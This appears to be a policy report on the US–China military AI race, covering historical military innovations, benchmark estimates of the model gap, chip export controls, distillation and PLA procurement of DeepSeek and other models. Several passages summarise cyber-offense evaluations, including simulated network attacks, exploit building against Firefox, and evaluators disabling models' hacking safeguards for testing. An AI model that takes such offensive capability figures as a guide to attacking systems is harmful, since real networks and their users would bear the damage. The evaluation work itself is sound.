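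In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and the best French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, presents Germany's victory that year as the extreme case of organisation beating equipment. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. The Germans massed their tanks in ten divisions that could move quickly and coordinate by radio, while the French scattered many of theirs among the infantry. The idea was already public, since Charles de Gaulle had called for a French armoured corps in a 1934 book.

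Some historians think this account gives the Germans too much credit. Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had prepared for a long war, and that the quick victory owed a lot to generals who went beyond their orders. That makes 1940 a weaker example of well-planned reform, though it is still a good reason not to judge armies by counting tanks.

The American lead of 1991 lasted longest. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with 38 days of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Guided weapons got much of the credit, although they made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles used.

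Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), doubts that technology alone can explain such low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought in tanks of 1960s design and did no worse than Army units with the newest ones. Iraqi crews had piled loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles revealed the tanks' positions without stopping American shells. Biddle simulated one tank battle on a computer and found that American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes or if the Americans lacked their best equipment.

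Biddle concludes that skill and technology each made the other more effective. Suppose better weapons alone would halve an army's losses, and better training alone would also halve them. If the two effects were independent, together they would cut losses to a quarter. Biddle argues that the combined effect is far larger, because advanced weapons make an enemy's mistakes much more deadly. An enemy that made fewer mistakes would have killed many more Americans. The 1991 Gulf War is therefore a poor guide to a war with China, whose forces have not fought a major war since 1979 and whose skill is largely unknown.

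Three of these four leads disappeared within about five years, and in all four cases organisation, skill or numbers mattered a great deal. Four cases cannot establish much more than that, especially since scholars pick them because they are famous or suit an argument. Adding the machine gun in colonial Africa, where the other side lacked the industry to copy it, would make the average lead longer and more profitable.

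### Money and organisation

Horowitz explains results like that of 1940 with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that whether a country benefits from a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much the armed forces have to change to use it. Cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses that help pay for it. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a service sees as its main job, or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An expensive innovation that fits the existing organisation tends to help countries that are already rich and strong. One that requires a big reorganisation can let other countries overtake the leading military, because the leader has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

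The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's main example. Britain invented it in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to help aim their guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Countries that copied the ship also had to learn how to fight with it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz thought China was only starting to become competent after 20 years of work.

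For AI, Horowitz described two possible futures. In one, military AI stays close to commercial AI and spreads quickly, so nobody keeps a lead for long. Armies would then have systems of similar quality and go back to competing on quantity. In the other, the most valuable uses have no commercial counterpart. Software that manages a whole battle at machine speed might be one such use. Rivals would struggle to copy these systems, and the first military to adopt them could keep a real advantage. Expensive computing would also favour the leaders, although Horowitz noted that a model needs much less computing to run than to train.

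Eight years later, the first future seems to describe AI models better, since American forces use commercial models and anyone can download an open-weight one. The second may still describe the systems that armed forces build around the models. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one task such as recognising images. He left AGI aside, except to say that one country was unlikely to get far enough ahead to make its lead permanent.

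The theory also suggests which kinds of AI a military will resist. Software that sorts drone video was easy to accept because it did not threaten any officer's career. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, might have led to an aircraft that did the work of fighter pilots. The US Navy instead chose to buy the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters in the air. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, though the Navy also needed tankers. Cases like this are hard to interpret because it is difficult to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried, as Horowitz admits about arguments from military culture.

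### Spreading a technology through the economy

Famous weapons may be the wrong sample for judging what earlier technological leads were worth. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) mentions a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that leaves out electricity.

The industrial revolution gave Europe a much bigger lead than any in the table. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land, up from about 35 per cent in 1800. Guns and steamships helped them expand, but those depended on machinery spreading through whole economies over a century.

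Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than others do, whoever invented them. Such technologies, which include steam power, electricity and the computer, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work best once people have changed other things to fit them. In the late 19th century Germany had the most advanced chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and basic chemical processes in many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding sees the deciding factor as education that produces many competent engineers rather than a few stars.

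Ding thinks the United States has the advantage in AI because China trails in software engineering and in how widely its companies use computing. But Kahl thinks Chinese firms are ahead in putting AI into machines. Both could be right if China adopts AI quickly in factories and slowly in offices.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss Ding's book with him. Daniel Drezner finds it more useful for explaining the past than for making policy, since nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread, and the benefits take decades to arrive. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the size of the US economy. Ding replies that power depends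 on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy at its peak reached 71 per cent of America's, while China's is now at about 65 per cent. That answers only part of Kang's point. Japan's output per head was already about 85 per cent of the American level by then, so it had little room left to catch up, while China still has plenty.

Ding's book is about economic power, but his earlier paper with Dafoe applies similar reasoning to armed forces, with electricity as the test case. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, rather than the death rays people at the time expected. It also gave them factories that could mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later it was building 30,000 a year.

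Radio took decades to spread through navies. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the Royal Navy still had only a patchy worldwide radio network by 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to fully integrate it into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, an American officer who did much to bring electricity into the Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

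In Horowitz's first scenario, commercial technology narrows the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe expect commercial technology to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in it, and they support this by comparing Britain and Russia. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat. Its military trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electrical goods. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when the First World War cut off imports, it could not make the missing parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders by listening in, and took 100,000 prisoners.

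To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a single type of weapon that needs a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines and had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war. The check is imperfect because submarines also depend on electrical equipment and Russia relied on Germany for their engines. It also compares only two countries.

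Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. That looks too slow, because AI already helps American forces choose targets, and an army can install software without rebuilding a factory. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that new technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity. But their estimate is for change across a whole military, and Maven's 100,000 users are still a small share of a department with nearly three million people.

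### Weapons too complex to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that Germany caught up with *Dreadnought* so fast because weapons were still simple. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Because so many parts can interfere with one another, a country needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and test facilities before it can use a stolen design. The design also leaves out much of what the original engineers learned by trial and error, because they could not write it all down.

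Gilli and Gilli use China's stealth fighter, the J-20, to test how easily a country can copy advanced weapons. Between 2007 and 2011 Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. By Gilli and Gilli's account it was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines, although China had spent some $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015. It wasn't especially cheap either, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million each against $143 million for the F-22. Even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after ending it.

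*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* is an interview by Gady (2019). In it, Mauro Gilli says the most common objection to his argument is that a country can do anything if it has the political will, and he answers that will does not replace experience. Gady raises a better objection, that China may not need to copy American weapons to defeat them. An anti-ship missile costs about $1 million at most, and the newest American aircraft carrier more than $13 billion, so China could buy around 13,000 missiles for the price of one carrier. Gilli concedes the point but notes that China is building carriers too, so it evidently doesn't think missiles are enough.

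Since 2019 China has fitted the J-20 with its own engines and built hundreds of the aircraft. In December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. The delay was therefore temporary, and the comparison with *Dreadnought* may exaggerate it. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) describes the battleship as a new combination of existing technologies and suggests guided weapons as a closer modern equivalent. China seems to have mastered guided weapons better than stealth.

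Gilli and Gilli were also too dismissive of simple weapons. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away, and that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people admitted. Three years later Russia and Ukraine were at war, and both came to depend on cheap drones made largely from commercial parts.

Gilli and Gilli think modern weapons are so specialised that civilian factories and skills no longer transfer to them, whereas Ding and Dafoe think a military cannot exploit a general-purpose technology without a strong civilian industry. How much a strong civilian economy helps probably depends on what the military is buying. A system that plans supply convoys is close to commercial software, but a stealth fighter has no commercial counterpart. China could therefore catch up quickly in the AI its officers use at their desks and much more slowly in the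 AI inside its most advanced weapons. Gilli and Gilli expect fitting AI into a weapon to take the same trial and error as developing the rest of it.

In all these cases, people did the research. Battleships could not design their successors, and electric light only let engineers work later. Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei, two reviewers of Ding's book, ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that AI could only complement an engineer's creativity and intuition. If AI learns to do the trial and error itself, a follower with good models could work out what the stolen designs leave out. But the leader could use the same ability to produce a new weapon before the follower finished copying the old one, and no historical case shows which would gain more.

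## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Estimates of the current American lead in AI range from a couple of weeks to ten months. One reason they vary so much is that many compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, rather than American models with Chinese ones. This comparison works as a measure of China's position only because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

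The most detailed tests come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which examined two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures the gap using votes by members of the public. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index built by a company. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the gap in hacking skills alone.

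| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | January 2026 | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, by public vote | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
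| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 3 months |

Epoch found an average gap of seven months between the countries, with a range of four to 14 months. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has put the gap at six to nine months. His estimate is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it overlaps with several of the measurements.

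### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent looks tiny because it expresses the gap as a percentage of a model's score on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, but the odds of winning a vote would stay the same. A model with a 39-point lead would win about 56 per cent of the votes.

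CAISI measures the gap by testing whether models solve hard problems correctly. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the model's chance of solving the task to be σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 for tasks far too hard for the model to 1 for very easy ones. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks how long ago American models had the ability that a Chinese model has now.

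On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as good. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it 39 per cent of the time. The same lead makes less difference on easy tasks. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's model should succeed 93 per cent of the time. The raw results follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and DeepSeek's model 97 per cent on one set of competition maths problems, but they scored 78 and 44 per cent on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

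PortBench is also private, which matters because developers can tune their models to public tests, and the answers can leak into training data. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, and outsiders cannot check a private test. But CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and the LessWrong analysis supports its finding.

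The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka takes the score of the best open-weight model and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had already launched the model on 23 October. Counting from the launch makes more sense for comparing countries and gives a lag of 52 days.

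Tests of the same model at about the same time can give opposite results about which country is ahead. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, the British and American testers published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

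General indexes disagree in the same way. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Raschka's index puts Kimi level with Claude Fable 5.1, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, on Epoch's index, Astra has a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. If Kimi is only level with Fable 5.1, it is almost certainly less capable than Astra, which contradicts the first result. At least one of the indexes is therefore misleading about general ability.

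Estimates of the gap in hacking ability agree more closely. Barry's figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the new model comparable to an American one from June, which puts the lag at four to five months. For AI in general, three to eight months seems a fair range. The longer estimates are probably a better guide for armed forces, because their hardest problems are unlikely to resemble public benchmarks.

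### Converting months into capability

How much better the leader's models are depends on the rate of progress as well as the lag in months. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, seven months of progress equals about 8 points (14 × 7/12), similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became three times as fast, at 42 points a year, the same seven months would equal about 24 points.

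The lag in months can shrink while the gap in points stays the same, if the leading models improve faster. At 42 points a year, the leader gains 8 points in a little over two months. If someone reports in 2028 that China is within two months of the United States, its models could still be as many points below the best American ones as they were when the lag was seven months.

These conversions are rough. In May, Epoch gave the average open-weight lag as four months or 8 points, which implies progress of 24 points a year rather than 14. The best models may have been improving unusually fast early in 2026. The top score also rises in jumps, which immediately widen the gap in points but hardly change the gap in months. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 on the day it came out, about four months of progress at the usual rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put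 the gap at only 5 points on 1 September, before that release.

### What comparisons of commercial models leave out

Most of these comparisons use models that anyone can buy or download, but the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

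CAISI's July assessment included Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, so it gives some idea of how much restricted models change the measured gap. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent, Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 scored 61, and China's GLM-5.2 scored 42. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.8 therefore doubles China's deficit from 19 points to 38. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling, scored 78 and beat Mythos Preview on one of the two hacking tests, so one company's restricted model is not necessarily far ahead of a competitor's public one.

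The real American lead is the public lead plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. For example, if the public lead is three months, and the Americans hold models back for three months and the Chinese for one, the real lead is five months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either delay is. The extra months help the armed forces only if the government has access to the unreleased models, as the NSA has to Mythos.

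A country also benefits from running more copies of a model. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute installed since 2022, and China has about 10 per cent. The United States could therefore run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. Chinese models are sometimes cheaper to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than a comparable American model, depending on the test. If Chinese models needed half as much compute per task, the American advantage would fall to about three and a half to one.

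Running extra copies of an AI model helps a military with work it can divide up, such as reading millions of intercepted messages, but helps less with finding a way into one important system. In Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which any army can afford.

Rankings can obscure differences in reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which is roughly the best models' chance in a single attempt. Repeated attempts were easy in the exercise because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real opponent, the first failed attempt could expose the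 whole operation.

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to reliability in ordinary work. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace the staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch found that OpenAI's model scored 17 points below Anthropic's on such tasks, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. A near tie between an American and a Chinese model on an index is therefore weak evidence that they would be equally useful to a military general staff.

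These comparisons all leave out secret military systems. Either country's armed forces could retrain a model on classified data and greatly improve it at one task, such as recognising the other's ships, without changing any public score.

### Chips, export controls and smuggling

America's lead in chips is far larger than its lead in models. Global additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that pace sevenfold growth takes a little over two years. If compute alone decided how good a country's models were, China would be about two years behind, but it is several months behind. Chinese companies must be making up the difference by using their chips more efficiently, getting compute that isn't counted in China's share, or learning from American models.

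Chinese companies get much of that extra compute by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A count of chips by location assigns these to other countries. A Chinese company can use them to train a commercial model, but the PLA could hardly rely on them in a war, because the US government could press the owners to cut off access, and processing military secrets in a foreign data centre would be risky.

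China's own chips are far from filling the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will improve a lot by 2030 but argues that export controls make it unlikely to catch up. Satellite images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, support this view. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and forecasts that it will remain far behind until at least 2028.

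Chip controls can change the balance faster than most sanctions because most of the world's AI chips are new. If additions double every nine months, as Epoch estimates, about half the compute ever installed is less than nine months old. A country that kept all its chips but lost access to new ones would have its share of the world total halved in nine months. For the same reason, a loophole that allowed a year of unrestricted buying could undo several years of controls.

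Smuggling is one of those loopholes. The Supermicro case involved $2.5 billion of servers, or about 60,000 chips, assuming each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. That is a lot for one scheme, but only about a sixteenth of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nobody knows how many schemes have gone undetected.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in the Senate on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is good evidence of smuggling because it strengthens the case for tighter export controls, which Nvidia opposes, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there is. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official told the senators that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing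 by Huang or the company, Newsweek reported.

Each H200 sold under license to a Chinese customer directly reduces the American advantage in compute. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and leave Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its chips. That could benefit the United States in the long run, but Chinese customers can use the chips as soon as they arrive. A customer's promise about how it will use them is hard to check, and China's policy of civil-military fusion gives the PLA a claim on civilian technology.

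### Distillation

Chinese companies can also save compute by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can do this with a customer account, without stealing the stronger model's parameters. This can save a lot of compute because the answers reflect experiments that the other company has already paid for. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

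On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, an article in The Next Web. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but the American complaint is that the companies lacked permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

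Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Anyone can buy American models' answers to coding questions, but the public versions block much of the hacking work. The testers had switched those blocks off for the American models, so they were comparing Kimi K3 with models whose hacking abilities Moonshot could not easily have copied.

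Kimi K3.1 Pro complicates that explanation. Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. This suggests that a Chinese model's weakness in hacking can be partly deliberate. Yet UK AISI found Kimi comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic's public model of the same generation, Fable 5, passes some requests to a weaker model as a safeguard, so ordinary customers could not have copied everything Mythos 5 does. Moonshot probably developed much of Kimi's hacking ability itself.

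The sooner an American company sells a new model, the sooner competitors can learn from it through distillation. If the company keeps the model private, it protects its lead but loses revenue that would pay for the next one, and American businesses and soldiers have to wait. For the US government, the best compromise may be early access for its own agencies while the public waits, though that depends on trust between companies and officials, which the dispute with Anthropic damaged. A follower can use distillation to get close to the leader but needs another way to get ahead, because a stronger model must exist before anyone can copy its answers.

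The importance of distillation may soon be easier to judge. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. If it does, Chinese companies were relying heavily on American technology. If they are still three or four months behind in late 2027, either they got around the measures or their own research is better than Washington thinks. A wider gap would not show which of the three measures had worked, since they all began together.

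### Electricity and factories

China's clearest advantage in infrastructure is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme to expand China's power supply, which could help it narrow the AI gap. With plentiful power, a data centre can compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them. But power cannot replace chips that Huawei is unable to produce. The site in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers, yet it has only a small fraction of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Electricity would matter much more if China began making good chips in large numbers, since it could then build data centres while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

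China also has the stronger manufacturing base. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, and The Next Web (2026) puts its rate of installation at nine times the American one. Many of those robots do simple, repetitive work that needs little AI, so the figures are better evidence of industrial capacity than of skill in AI. In a long war, that capacity could matter more than a few months' lead in models, because an army with slightly worse drone software may still win if its factories can replace drones several times as fast.

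Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though CIW cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Much of the American money goes into data centres, adding to an existing US advantage. Investors have less reason to fund spare capacity in drone and missile factories because it sits idle in peacetime, so the government would have to pay for it.

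## Procurement records and official documents from the two militaries

Good models and plenty of chips help a military only once it has bought AI and put it to use. The public evidence of that is mostly documents, and the two countries produce different kinds. The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases online. Researchers have collected thousands of these notices, but they rarely find out what happened afterwards. American officials publish strategies, talk to reporters and face lawsuits from suppliers, so outsiders know more about how the Pentagon's purchases turned out.

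### The PLA's idea of intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation to informatisation to intelligentisation. Mechanisation means modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through networks and shared data. Intelligentisation adds AI to make sense of the data, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is working on informatisation and intelligentisation at the same time (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026).

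The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of how to fight is probably "system destruction warfare". This means paralysing an opponent by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts instead of wearing down its forces. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA would use AI to help find the weak points. If an American fleet depended on a few satellites and one fuel depot, the PLA would want software that could identify this before a war began. AI is therefore more central to Chinese planning than it would be if the PLA only wanted better missiles.

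Probasco and colleagues also suggest that the PLA wants advice from AI because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. That could backfire, since an officer who makes poor decisions without AI may not recognise a poor recommendation from it.

### What Chinese units have tried to buy

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, or tenders, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found these with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, and then read a large part of the collection themselves.

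One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, find ships and submarines, make deepfakes or interfere with satellite signals. Many of the requests seem meant to offset American strengths at sea and in space. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets. Suppliers often had to finish within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and doesn't expect all of them to work.

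*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the average contract would pay for six Nvidia AI chips.

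Spending was growing at a moderate pace. The number of awards made from May to December rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (the study gives 16 per cent, which does not match its own counts). Their value rose by 12.5 per cent. Both CSET collections end just before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, so they do not cover any increase that followed.

The PLA may not announce every award, and one project can produce several notices, so dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share of projects that led to a contract. Both collections also leave out classified purchases, so the small budgets may reflect what the PLA is willing to advertise more than what it spends on AI.

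The award notices are better evidence about who supplies the PLA. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, and almost three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Civil-military fusion therefore has some substance, though McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had brought these companies in. But 11 of the top 15 suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence industry. Many tenders also require bidders to have been in business for three years, which excludes the newest firms.

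### The models the PLA asks for by name

A contractor can download an open-weight model and build a military system around it without involving the model's developer. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to a firm in Shanxi that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips.

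The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so the dozens of documents that mentioned DeepSeek were perhaps one in 100,000. Reuters reporters, who received the findings early, saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). BusinessWorld adds that the reporters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

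The PLA has since widened its choice of models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. The PLA procurement records in that investigation, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), list five families of models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several more requests from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

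| Date | What the unit wanted | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt for an office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise attack and defence | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
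| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

The two requests for a cyber range show how little a tender proves. Both required DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A second unit may have copied the wording because the first range was a success, or the first purchase may have failed and the PLA had to advertise it again. The committees identified no real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

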